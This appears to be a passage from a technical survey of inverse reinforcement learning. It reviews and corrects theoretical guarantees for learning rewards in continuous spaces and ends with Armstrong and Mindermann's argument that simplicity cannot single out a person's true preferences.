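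Komanduru and Honorio tested their method on 30 random environments with 5 states and 5 actions and 30 with 7 of each, all at γ = 0.1. It succeeded in almost every trial once the number of samples passed the theoretical level, while Ng and Russell's linear program did much worse. The linear program requires only a non-negative margin in each state, so it can return a reward under which two actions tie according to the estimates. A tiny error in those estimates is then enough to make the wrong action better.

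In the conference's published reviews of Komanduru and Honorio, one reviewer asked how much the separability assumption limits generality, and raised the score after reading the reply. Another wanted tests on larger and more realistic tasks, such as navigation or Atari games.

Komanduru and Honorio also give a check that does not require knowing β. If F̂ is off by at most η and the returned reward's total size is below 1/η, the reward explains the policy. On a continuous state space, the similar check from the previous section still works with estimated transitions, but the size must be below 1/(η + cρ).

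### Experiments with random polynomials

To test the continuous method, Dexter and colleagues generated random transition densities of the form

T(s′|s) = (1 − s²)p(s′) + s²q(s′),

where p and q are random polynomial densities. The next state follows p if the current state is at the centre and q if it is at either end.

The first experiment estimated Z with 5, 15 and 25 basis functions. Reaching a given error took fewer samples than Theorem 3 requires. It compared the estimates with the first k rows and columns of Z, so it measured sampling error but not truncation error.

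The second experiment tested the whole method on a problem with three actions, γ = 0.7, c = 0.05, 1/β = 26.5 and Δ = 1.45. For several values of k, the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is now the observed failure rate, rose linearly with n/k², as it should if the formula in Theorem 6 has the right form. In further tests on other random problems, problems with a smaller β needed more samples.

The test described in the supplement weakens this evidence. It counts a reward as correct if α̂ᵀF̂^(a)φ(s) is positive at 100 test states, using the estimated F̂ instead of the true F, though the formula may be a misprint. The linear program already forces this quantity to be at least 1 at its own checkpoints, so this test would miss most errors in the estimated transitions. Dexter and colleagues also checked several problems more directly by simulating the true environment for six steps from each of 100 starting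 states. The first action earned more reward than the alternatives every time.

They also argue that truncation error must fall quickly with k because polynomials are infinitely differentiable. Differentiability doesn't guarantee this in a trigonometric basis, since polynomials generally take different values at −1 and 1. For a density proportional to (s′ − 0.5)², the coefficient for sin mπs′ shrinks only as 0.77/m. Getting it below 0.0001, the value used in the numerical example above, would take about 15,000 basis functions.

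The largest problem is that the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions, so its results do not test the guarantee, though the method may well have worked. At γ = 0.7, condition (ii) requires Δ to be below 0.71, and even the weaker condition of Lemma 4 requires it to be below 1.43. The reported value is 1.45.

### Why the guarantee needs a discount factor below one half

Condition (ii) rules out every environment with γ ≥ 0.5 if the orthonormal basis contains a constant function, which on this interval must be φ₁ = 1/√2. The paper does not mention this restriction.

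1. A density integrates to 1, so the integral of T(s′|s,a) over s′ is 1 for every s.
2. The integral of φ₁ from −1 to 1 is √2. Every other basis function is orthogonal to φ₁, so its integral is 0.
3. Integrating the expansion of T over s′ therefore leaves only the first row of Z: √2 Σ_j Z_1j φ_j(s) = 1.
4. Since 1 = √2 φ₁(s), this means Σ_j Z_1j φ_j(s) = φ₁(s). The coefficients in an orthonormal basis are unique, so the first row of Z is (1, 0, 0, …).
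5. The absolute values in that row add up to 1, so ‖Z‖ is at least 1, and so is Δ. Condition (ii) then gives 1 ≤ Δ < 1/(2γ), which is possible only if γ < 0.5.

If the constant function were scaled to 1, as it appears in the paper, the first entry would be 0.5 and the conflict would disappear. But the basis would no longer be orthonormal, and multiplying the matrices would not give the density two steps ahead.

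With γ below 0.5, a reward three steps ahead counts for less than an eighth as much as an equal immediate reward. The two-action environment narrowly fails the condition at its original discount factor of 0.5.

The restriction comes from a loose step in the proof. To apply Lemma 4, Dexter and colleagues need a bound on the norm of the estimate Ẑ, and they let it exceed Δ by as much as 1/(2γ). By Theorem 3, it exceeds Δ by at most 2ε. Using this smaller number in Lemma 4 gives

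‖F̂ − F‖ ≤ 4ε/[1 − γ(Δ + 2ε)]²,

and for small ε this needs only Δ < 1/γ. In the numerical example with γ = 0.3, the change cuts the number of samples per action from 160 billion to about 1.1 billion. It also allows discount factors above one half, although at γ = 0.9 no row's absolute values may add up to more than about 1.11.

The proof assumes Δ < 1/γ, but F exists even without this condition. Each entry of the rth power of Z^(a1) is the double integral of φ_i(s′)φ_j(s) times the density of the state r steps later. In the trigonometric basis, no entry exceeds √2 in absolute value, so the discounted sum of these powers converges entry by entry for every γ below 1. This helps explain how the algorithm could work at γ = 0.7 without a guarantee.

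### One action for the whole interval

The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator takes a1 in every state. This excludes some ordinary behaviour, such as that of the driver in the earlier example who steers towards the centre line. A general argument, also not in the paper, shows that the assumption excludes every policy that switches between actions if the transition densities vary continuously with the current state.

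Take a state-only reward with a bounded value function V. The gap in value between actions a and b is

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = γ ∫ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] V(s′) ds′.

1. The densities vary continuously with s, so this gap does too.
2. If a is strictly better than every other action at some state, it is therefore still strictly better at all states close enough to it.
3. Suppose the policy is strictly optimal everywhere and uses at least two actions. Start at a state where it takes a and move towards one where it takes another action. Somewhere on the way is a boundary point, with states arbitrarily close to it where a is best and others where a is not best.
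4. Some action is strictly best at the boundary point itself. By step 2, the same action must be best at all nearby states, which contradicts step 3.

So only a policy that takes the same action everywhere can be strictly optimal at every point of the interval. For any other policy, Theorem 6 does not apply, no matter how many samples the observer collects. With finitely many states, the argument fails at step 2, because a state need not have others arbitrarily close to it.

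*Reward Compatibility* describes both this result and the finite-state one as applying to strictly separable problems. This is accurate, but the condition excludes far more behaviour on an interval than on a finite list of states. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) note in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* that earlier theory mostly dealt with demonstrators who always take a1. Their paper allows more general policies. Requiring only approximate optimality removes the obstacle at the switching point.

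### The Fourier case

The conditions of Theorem 6 concern infinite matrices, which are hard to check directly. Lemma 7 is meant to replace them with a smoothness condition on the transition densities when the basis is trigonometric. Differentiate T(s′|s,a) three times with respect to s′ and three times with respect to s. If the result is always smaller in absolute value than

π⁶Δ/ζ(3), where ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … ≈ 1.202,

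and Δ is below 1/(2γ), the lemma concludes that conditions (i) and (ii) hold, with ρ about 17.2Δ. It also concludes that a truncation error of ε needs only about √(Δ/ε) basis functions, up to a constant factor. A corollary then gives a total sample size of order β⁻³ log(1/(βδ)), provided that Δ can be kept below 1/(4γ).

The lemma cannot be right as stated, because its assumption does not limit the coefficients that involve the constant function. Action a2 in the two-action environment has the density 0.5 − 0.1 sin πs′, which does not depend on the current state s, so its derivative with respect to s is zero. The lemma would then imply that ‖Z‖ is smaller than every positive Δ, but the first row of Z alone makes ‖Z‖ at least 1. The same problem affects any part of a density that depends only on the next state, including a very sharp peak that takes many basis functions to describe.

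The error is in the step that recovers the coefficients of T from those of its derivative. Differentiating a constant gives zero, so the derivative contains no information about the first row or first column of Z.

The proof also uses the wrong frequencies. The third basis function is cos πs, and differentiating it three times multiplies its amplitude by π³, but the proof uses (3π)³. For the density 0.5 + 0.4 cos πs cos πs′, the smoothness condition allows any Δ above 0.48. With Δ close to 0.48, the proof implies that the coefficient of the cosine term is below about 0.0006, but the actual coefficient is 0.4.

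A corrected lemma would have to require densities that join smoothly at −1 and 1, bound the third derivative of the next-state density averaged over starting states, and use larger constants. The first row of Z needs no bound because it is always (1, 0, 0, …). With these changes, the coefficients still shrink fast enough for the number of basis functions to grow as 1/√ε. The corollary would still require γ < 0.25, since Δ cannot be below 1.

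The conference page for the paper by Dexter and colleagues lists no correction.

### More than one dimension

Most systems need more than one number to describe their state. The method extends in principle to d dimensions, because products of one-dimensional basis functions form a basis there, but the number of checkpoints grows exponentially with d. At 40 checkpoints per dimension, a six-dimensional state needs about 4 billion. Dexter and colleagues think exponential growth is probably unavoidable without further assumptions, because it already occurs with finitely many states, where d variables with 10 values each have 10^d combinations.

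Their Theorem 8 avoids this when the state splits into independent components of at most q dimensions each. For every action, the density of the next state must be a product with one factor per component, and each factor may depend only on the current value of its own component. If a reward R^(j) solves the problem for each component j, the sum of these rewards solves the whole problem, because the expected total reward is a sum over components and a1 is the best action in every term. The work required grows in proportion to the number of components and exponentially only in q.

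Dexter and colleagues motivate the assumption with neurological evidence that people break large tasks into smaller ones, and with an earlier model of human navigation that did the same. They say it is unclear how restrictive the assumption would be in other applications.

It is very restrictive in mechanical systems. A car's next position depends on its speed, so position and speed have to belong to the same component. The theorem also requires a1 to be strictly better than every alternative in each component separately. A driver who accepts higher fuel consumption to arrive sooner doesn't satisfy this, because the faster option is worse in the fuel component. The requirement also fails if a1 and an alternative have identical effects on some component, because no reward for that component can make a1 strictly better. This last case is easy to repair, because a1 is still strictly better in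 the sum if it is at least as good in every component and strictly better in one.

### What the program returns

Dexter and colleagues call the output a "correct reward function", meaning one under which the given policy is optimal. The probability 1 − δ refers to correctness in this sense. They also suggest a reward function can give insight into an agent's preferences, but Theorem 6 does not bound the distance between the returned reward and the demonstrator's own.

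Better estimates of the transitions don't necessarily reduce that distance. Metelli and colleagues showed that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, tiny errors in the transitions can move the feasible set a long way if rewards must depend only on the state, favour the demonstrated action by a minimum margin, or stay the same at every step. In their example of the last restriction, the feasible sets for the true and estimated transitions are at least 1/4 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. Dexter and colleagues impose all three restrictions, but in problems with an infinite horizon.

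In the two-action environment with γ = 0.3, the returned reward approaches 5 sin πs as the number of samples grows, even if the demonstrator's reward is 3 sin πs + cos πs, which also favours the middle.

We now replace the two actions with X and Y, whose effects do not depend on the current state. The table gives the average reward at the next state under each reward function.

| Action | Density of the next state | Returned reward | Demonstrator's reward |
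|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 + 0.1 sin πs′ | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.5 + 0.05 sin πs′ + 0.4 cos πs′ | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A machine that optimises the returned reward always chooses X, while the demonstrator would always choose Y.

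## Other guarantees for continuous and large state spaces

The guarantee of Dexter and colleagues covers only finitely many actions and a demonstrator who takes the same action in every state. Kamoutsi and colleagues keep the exact optimiser but allow continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and let the demonstrator follow any policy, including one that randomises or depends on the past.

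### Describing every feasible reward

Kamoutsi and colleagues represent a policy by the states and actions it visits. Its *occupation measure* μ gives the expected discounted number of visits to any set B of state-action pairs:

μ(B) = Σ_t γ^t × P[(s_t,a_t) is in B].

The measure μ has total mass 1/(1 − γ), and the value of the policy is the integral of the reward against it, ∫ r dμ. A measure belongs to some policy exactly when, for every set of states, the discounted visits to that set equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits that lead there. Both the value and this condition are linear in μ, so finding the best policy is a linear program with infinitely many unknowns.

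Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose best value bounds that of the first. The unknown in this one is a function V of the state. It must satisfy V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)|s,a] for every state and action, and its average over the starting states should be as small as possible. The gap in this inequality is

ζ(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a] − r(s,a),

which is the shortfall from the formula of Metelli and colleagues. Kamoutsi and colleagues work with costs, but in terms of rewards their Theorem 3.1 reads as follows. The demonstrator's policy, with occupation measure μ_E, is optimal under r exactly when some Lipschitz function V gives

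ζ(s,a) ≥ 0 for all s and a, and ∫ ζ dμ_E = 0.

The second condition, known as complementary slackness, means that the demonstrator takes actions with a positive shortfall only with probability zero. The argument is short:

1. By the balance condition, ∫ ζ dμ equals the average of V over the starting states minus the value of the policy, whichever policy μ belongs to.
2. If ζ is never negative, no policy can have a value above that average.
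3. If ∫ ζ dμ_E is zero, the demonstrator's policy reaches the average, so it is optimal.
4. Conversely, if the demonstrator's policy is optimal, the best possible value function satisfies both conditions.

Suppose a driver's position relative to the centre line, s, lies between −1 and 1. The driver can choose any correction a between −1 and 1, and the next position is s + a, cut off at the edges of the road. The driver always chooses a = −s, which returns the car to the centre in one step. Under the reward −s², the best value function is also −s², and an action's shortfall is γ times the square of the next position. The shortfall is never negative and is zero for the driver's own action, so the reward is feasible.

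### Where smoothness comes in

Step 4 requires the optimal value function to be Lipschitz. Kamoutsi and colleagues assume that the state and action spaces are closed, bounded regions and that the reward is Lipschitz in both state and action. They also assume that the transitions vary smoothly, meaning that for any function u of the next state with Lipschitz constant 1, E[u(s′)|s,a] changes by at most L_P per unit change in the state or action.

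They conclude that the value function is also Lipschitz, but their assumptions don't guarantee this. Suppose the state lies between −1 and 1 and doubles at every step until it reaches an end, where it stays. The reward is the distance from 0, and γ = 0.9. All the assumptions hold, with L_P = 2. But halving a small starting distance only delays reaching the end by one step, which multiplies the value by about 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the value function becomes infinitely steep at 0. The value function is Lipschitz if, in addition, γL_P < 1 or the transition density is Lipschitz in the state and action. Many models with smooth random noise satisfy the second condition.

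### Excluding trivial rewards

Constant rewards, including zero, pass the test for any policy. Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude them by requiring the shortfalls to add up to 1 over the whole space of states and actions:

∫∫ ζ(s,a) ds da = 1.

Under a constant reward, all actions are equally good, so the shortfalls are all zero and cannot add up to 1. This argument requires every state to be reachable, because in a region the demonstrator could never enter, V can be larger than the true value, and a constant reward can then meet the condition.

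The normalisation fixes the scale of the reward and rules out indifference, but the other ambiguities remain. Potential shaping changes V but not ζ, and many different shortfalls have the same total. With γ = 0.5, the rewards −1.09s² and −0.86|s| both explain the driver's behaviour and satisfy the normalisation, but they imply different attitudes to risk. A driver with the first reward would choose being 0.5 from the centre for certain over a coin toss between 0 and 0.9, while a driver with the second would choose the coin toss.

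### Sampling the constraints

To make the problem finite, Kamoutsi and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of n_r chosen functions and V as a weighted sum of n_V others. The absolute values of each set of weights may add up to at most θ. They then look for the weights that allow the smallest ε for which

- ∫ ζ dμ_E ≤ ε,
- ζ(s,a) ≥ −ε for all s and a,
- the shortfalls add up to 1.

If a reward meets the first two conditions, the demonstrator's policy is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal under it, which is 11ε at γ = 0.9. The converse also holds. The smallest possible ε is zero if the chosen functions can represent the demonstrator's reward and value function exactly. Otherwise, it is at most proportional to the approximation error. A large ε is therefore a sign that the analyst needs more functions.

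The second condition still has to hold at infinitely many pairs (s,a). Dexter and colleagues check it at evenly spaced states, whereas Kamoutsi and colleagues check it at N randomly drawn pairs, a technique called the scenario approach.

1. The program has n_r + n_V + 1 unknowns, and a convex program with few unknowns depends on only a few of its constraints. Once N is large enough, its solution will therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, violate the condition on at most a small fraction p of all pairs.
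2. Suppose every ball of radius ϱ in the space of states and actions has a probability of at least g(ϱ) under the sampling distribution. If p is below g(ϱ), the violations cannot fill a whole ball, so every pair that violates the condition is within ϱ of one that satisfies it.
3. The shortfall changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L depends on θ and on the Lipschitz constants of the transitions and the chosen functions. No violation can therefore exceed Lϱ.

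Setting ϱ = ε/L keeps the extra error from sampling below ε. The required N is the smallest for which

Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(N,i) p^i (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ δ, with n = n_r + n_V + 1 and p = g(ε/L).

Here C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The required N grows roughly as n/p. The probability of a small ball shrinks as its radius to the power D, where D is the total number of state and action dimensions, so N grows as (L/ε)^D.

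For example, suppose every state and action variable ranges from 0 to 1, sampling is uniform, and there are nine reward functions and three value functions. Suppose also that all the Lipschitz constants are 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The bound θ must then be just above 10, because the program has to allow θ > 1/((1 − γ) × volume). (The theorem has the dimension in place of the volume, but its proof uses the volume.) This gives L ≈ 65.

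| Dimensions of the state | Dimensions of the action | Constraints to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17 million |
| 2 | 1 | 21 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 35 trillion |

Random sampling does not reduce the burden here. In the first row, a regular grid of about 210,000 pairs would put every pair within the same distance ϱ of a checked one and give the same guarantee with certainty. Kamoutsi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only small and medium-sized problems. They suggest that drawing pairs from the demonstrator's occupation measure might scale better, but leave this for future work.

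A second theorem covers an observer who knows neither the policy nor the transitions. This observer has m recorded demonstrations and a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The theorem requires

m ≥ 8K²θ²n_r log(8n_r/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²),

where K is the largest absolute value of the chosen reward functions. In the example, with K = 1, this is about 520 million demonstrations of 30 steps each. The simulator also has to return many next states for every sampled pair.

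Kamoutsi and colleagues tested both versions on a controller with one state variable s and one action variable a, where the next state is −1.5s + a plus noise and γ = 0.99. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The returned reward met the ε-conditions more often as N grew, and far fewer samples than the theorem requires were enough. Meeting these conditions means only that the demonstrator's policy is nearly optimal under the returned reward.

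### Grading rewards

*Reward Compatibility* grades each reward by how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best policy under that reward. The feasible rewards are those with a shortfall of zero.

When there are very many states, a reward's grade is easier to estimate than the exact boundary of the feasible set. Suppose a driver crosses a certain bridge on one trip in a million. A reward under which the driver takes the wrong lane on the bridge is not feasible, so an observer who has never seen the driver there cannot know the exact feasible set. But if taking the wrong lane lowers the total reward for a trip by at most 1, it lowers the average over all trips by at most a millionth, so the observer can grade the reward almost correctly without seeing the driver on the bridge.

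Grades are comparable only between rewards of similar size. The zero reward has a perfect grade, and dividing any reward by 1,000 makes its shortfall 1,000 times smaller. A good grade is also weak evidence about rare situations. For example, the recorded trips are compatible with almost any feeling the driver might have about the bridge.

### Noisily rational demonstrators on general spaces

Cao and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states, a noisily rational demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the counterpart for Borel spaces, which include finite sets, intervals, vectors of measurements and nearly any other space used in practice. The paper assumes that the demonstrator acts for a fixed number of steps T without discounting, and it allows the reward r_t(s,a) and the transitions to change from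 step to step. If the actions are continuous, π(a|s) is a probability density.

Suppose we add h_t(s,a) to a bounded reward. According to the theorem, the distribution of trajectories stays the same exactly when

h_t(s,a) = ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_{t+1}(s′)|s,a] + n_t(s,a)

for some bounded functions ψ_1, …, ψ_T of the state, with ψ_{T+1} = 0, and some n_t that is zero along the demonstrator's trajectories with probability 1. The ψ terms are potential shaping, and n_t changes the reward only at pairs the demonstrator never visits.

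The proof uses the identity λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Let ψ_t be the change in the value function when we add h. The log-probability of an action then changes by

(1/λ)(h_t(s,a) + E[ψ_{t+1}(s′)|s,a] − ψ_t(s)).

If the trajectory distribution stays the same, this must be zero wherever the demonstrator goes, which gives the formula. Conversely, shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and n_t contributes nothing, so the best policy stays the same.

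The reward does not affect which state-action pairs are never visited. A noisily rational demonstrator gives every action positive probability or density, so it misses a region only if the starting states and the transitions make it unreachable. For example, if every recorded trip starts north of a river that has no crossing, the trips provide no information about the streets to the south, whatever the travellers want.

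The reward can change over time, so a separate function ψ_t can be chosen freely at each step. Behaviour near a deadline can narrow these functions down only if the reward is the same at every step, as Cao and colleagues assumed in their result on deadlines.

### How fast the estimate improves

To estimate a reward from n demonstrations, *Fast Rates* restricts it to a weighted sum of d known features, r_t(s,a) = w·φ_t(s,a). The estimator picks the weights w that minimise

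J(w) − w·φ̄,

where φ̄ is the average feature total in the demonstrations, and J(w) is the best achievable sum of reward and entropy bonus. *Fast Rates* calls this min-max inverse reinforcement learning, because an inner maximisation over policies defines J. The function is convex. Unless the minimum lies on the edge of the allowed range, the policy for the chosen weights has the same expected feature totals as the demonstrations.

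The curvature of J shows which weights the data can identify. It is the matrix

H = (1/λ) E[Z Zᵀ],

where Z has one entry per feature and adds up, over the steps of a trajectory, how much each chosen action raised the expected total of that feature compared with the policy's average action. If J is flat in some direction, moving the weights that way amounts to shaping or to a change at unvisited pairs, and no number of demonstrations in this environment can determine it. The flat directions are the same for all weights, so an observer who knows the environment can check for them before collecting any data.

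Suppose there are none, and let w* be the best weights in the class. Once n passes a threshold, the estimate ŵ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*) ≤ constant × [ d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(hn²) ],

where B bounds the feature totals and h is the smallest eigenvalue of H, its curvature in the flattest direction. The *effective dimension* d* is the trace of ΣH^(-1), where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals across demonstrations. The mismatch between the estimated and observed distributions of trajectories falls at the same rate of 1/n, down to the level that the best weights achieve. *Fast Rates* measures it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. Earlier bounds for related measures of error fell only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound by a factor of 100 took 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times.

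The bound does not contain the dimension of the state, but the observer still has to know the environment and compute J(w), which means finding the best policy for each candidate reward. On a large continuous space, that may be the harder part. The bound also depends heavily on the restriction to d features, and w* describes the demonstrator's own reward only if that reward is a weighted sum of them. The theorem leaves its constant unspecified, so it gives a rate but not a specific number of demonstrations.

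If the transitions and starting state are deterministic and the demonstrator's reward is in the class, d* equals λd. *Fast Rates* proves that in this case every estimator has an error of at least order λd/n with probability at least one half, so the rate can be improved by at most logarithmic factors.

Random outcomes can make d* much larger. Suppose a demonstrator with λ = 1 chooses once between option A, which gives one unit of some good, and option B, which gives nothing. It values the good at 1.386 per unit, so it chooses A 80% of the time, and d* is 1. If B instead leads to a fair coin toss between gaining and losing 10 units, B's average outcome and the choice probabilities stay the same, but d* rises to 126. This is because the estimator matches feature totals, and the coin toss makes them vary widely. About 12,600 demonstrations are then needed for the precision that 100 gave in the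 first case.

Fitting the choice probabilities directly by maximum likelihood would avoid this, because the coin flip doesn't affect the choice. The two methods agree with unlimited data, and with limited data if transitions are deterministic. But with random transitions, maximum likelihood can be hard to compute. *Fast Rates* gives a two-step example with two states, two actions and one recorded trajectory. The loss is 1.29 at one set of weights and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. An algorithm that only takes steps that lower the loss can get stuck near the worse of two such points. Whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute under random transitions remains open.

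For imitation in the same environment, inferring a reward may not help. *Fast Rates* notes that Foster and colleagues (2024) proved the same d/n rate for behavioural cloning when the logarithm of the policy is, up to normalisation, linear in d features. Inferring the reward is worthwhile when a simple reward produces a policy that is hard to write down, or when someone needs the reward itself.

### Fitting the policy first

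Solving a planning problem for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* instead fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning and then computes a reward from it. It does this for the normalisations introduced earlier, which fix the average reward Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state.

The unknown value function v of a noisily rational demonstrator solves an equation with a log-sum-exp in it, often called the soft Bellman equation. Once we know the policy, the equation becomes linear. With λ = 1, taking the μ-weighted average of Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit, and inserting the known average g, gives

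v(s) = g(s) − Σ_a μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σ_a μ(a|s) E[v(s′)|s,a].

So −v is the value of following the policy μ under the reward log π − g. Evaluating a given policy under a given reward is a standard task, and ordinary regression can do it. The method, called GenPQR, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Its predicted probabilities are the estimate of π.
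2. Estimate the action value Q of μ under the reward log π − g. One way is fitted Q-evaluation, which starts from a rough guess and repeatedly regresses log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′,b) on the recorded states and actions.
3. Return Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

The recorded transitions (s,a,s′) are enough for all three steps, so there is no need for a simulator.

The thermostat from the section on basis expansions shows what the choice of average does. Its policy left the coefficient b₂ of the squared deviation in the value function free. Leaving out constants and terms linear in s or a, three normalisations give three rewards:

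| Assumed reward in each state | b₂ | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Making no adjustment gives 0 | 1 | −3sa − 2.5a² |
| The demonstrator's average is the same in every state | 0 | −2(a + s/2)² |
| The demonstrator's average is −1.75s² | −2 | −1.5s² − a² |

The first row is an anchor at a single action. When adjustments vary continuously, an adjustment of exactly zero has probability zero, so the estimate there has to use data from nearby actions. An average over the demonstrator's own actions uses all the data. If the observer has separate records of how well the demonstrator did at each temperature, the last row shows how those records could determine b₂.

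Records of long-run outcomes can serve the same purpose. If h(s) is the known long-run value of a reference policy μ, such as standard medical care, setting g(s) = h(s) − γ Σ_a μ(a|s) E[h(s′)|s,a] makes the inferred reward consistent with these values.

The identification result requires coverage of both actions and states. The demonstrator must take every action with positive probability, and log π must be bounded, so no action can become arbitrarily rare. The thermostat satisfies this only if temperatures and adjustments stay within a limited range. The transitions must also not lead into regions that have probability zero among the sampled states. Under these conditions, the recovered reward is correct except on sets of probability zero.

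With limited data, GenPQR's error bounds separate the error in the policy from the error in Q. If Q is estimated by fitted Q-evaluation, they also separate the errors caused by too simple a regression class, finite samples, and stopping after finitely many rounds. A rough calculation shows why the first step, estimating the policy, matters so much. If the estimate of log π is off by at most η everywhere and the second step is exact, the reward is off by at most 2η/(1 − γ). Estimating a probability of 0.02 as 0.01 gives an error of 0.69 in the logarithm, and at γ = 0.95 errors of that size could change the reward by up to about 28.

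GenPQR generalises DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues that relies on a single anchor action. In experiments, GenPQR recovered the reward more accurately than DeepPQR. It also stayed stable when the anchor action was rare or there were many actions, while DeepPQR deteriorated. In a test with 20 actions, adding a separate sample of states and outcomes further improved the recovered reward.

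### One long recording

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* also fits the policy first, but uses a single long recording of the demonstrator, in which each state depends on the one before. The state is a vector of d numbers, and there are finitely many actions. The observer estimates the policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity, then uses least squares to choose one of the rewards that fit.

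The bounds measure this reward's mean squared error over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits in the long run. Large errors in rarely visited states therefore add little to this average, even though someone may later want to use the reward in those states.

*Statistical analysis* derives explicit rates for action values that are Hölder-smooth in the state, meaning they have a certain number of derivatives and the last does not change too abruptly. It represents the policies with neural networks that have few non-zero weights. Smoothness matters because the analysis does not assume a short list of features fixed in advance. In ordinary regression on a function with smoothness α, the best possible mean squared error falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)). With α = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and 316 times as much in six. The data requirement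 still grows much more slowly with dimension than the number of constraints for Kamoutsi and colleagues, but this depends on the function being smooth.

If the transitions are also unknown, the observer approximates them with finitely many basis functions and solves the resulting equations step by step along the recording. The error bound then includes the error from the policy, plus terms for the basis approximation and the iterative solution. *Statistical analysis* also proves a lower bound on the error for rewards with a known shaping function, so estimating the policy remains statistically difficult even when the ambiguity is settled.

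### Comparing the guarantees

The methods in the table for exact optimisers certify that a reward explains the behaviour. *Fast Rates* can recover the demonstrator's own reward if it is a weighted sum of the chosen features, and GenPQR can do so if the assumed average reward is correct. The least-squares reward is chosen only by convention. All three methods for noisy demonstrators assume that λ is known.

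| Work | Demonstrator | States and actions | Main assumptions | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter and colleagues | Exact optimiser who takes one action everywhere | An interval; finitely many actions | Transitions expand in a basis; β-separability; γ below 0.5 if the basis contains a constant | One state-only reward | The policy is strictly optimal under it, with high probability |
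| Kamoutsi and colleagues | Exact optimiser with any policy | Bounded and continuous | Lipschitz transitions and rewards; the chosen functions fit well | One normalised reward | The policy is nearly optimal under it, with high probability |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Noisily rational, with a fixed number of steps | Any Borel spaces | Known environment; reward linear in d features; no flat directions | Feature weights | Squared error, weighted by H, falls as 1/n |
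| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* | Noisily rational | General states; finitely many or continuous actions | Every action has positive probability; the data cover the next states; a specified average reward | The reward with that average | Error bounded by the errors in the policy and in Q |
| *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* | Noisily rational, in one long recording | Vectors of d numbers; finitely many actions | Smooth action values, for explicit rates | The least-squares reward | Bounds on the average squared error over visited states and actions |

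## Learning human values from people who are not ideal demonstrators

Theorems about inverse reinforcement learning assume that the observer knows the rule by which the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. People systematically deviate from all the standard rules. They overvalue near-term rewards, misjudge odds and give losses more weight than gains. An observer learning people's values from their behavior must therefore infer both the reward and the rule.

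### Every reward fits some rule

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a *planner* p as a rule that turns any reward r into a policy p(r). The planner therefore represents all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The paper assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so watching the person for longer would give no new information. A planner and a reward fit this policy if p(r) = π.

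They first prove that every reward fits some planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Other planners can also lead to very different rewards. If the demonstrator in the two-state example always heads for R, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the total reward | 1 for each step that begins in R |
| Minimises the total reward | −1 for each step that begins in R |
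| Heads for R whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Maximises only the immediate reward | 1 for heading for R, 0 for heading for L |

Observing someone in more environments doesn't reveal whether they are maximising or minimising their reward. Amin and Singh's experiments identify a state-only reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor, provided the person optimises it exactly. Someone who minimised the negative of that reward would make the same choices in every experiment, so the observer would infer the negative of their true reward.

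Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show what this means in practice. If every reward remains possible, then for any policy a machine follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward. Suppose a machine has to choose once between two options, one worth 1 to the person and the other worth −1, without knowing which is which. If it picks one, it may lose 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, which is the best it can do.

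### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't exclude a planner that ignores the reward, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

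1. Take the simplest pair (p, r) that fits. Applying p to r gives the policy π, and a program needs very little extra code to do this.
2. A program that has π needs only a little more code to produce the planner "follow π whatever the reward", together with a reward of zero.
3. This pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, where c is a small number that depends on the programming language.

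The same argument applies to a planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A program can also turn any pair that fits into one with the opposite reward, by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. This again adds at most c bits.

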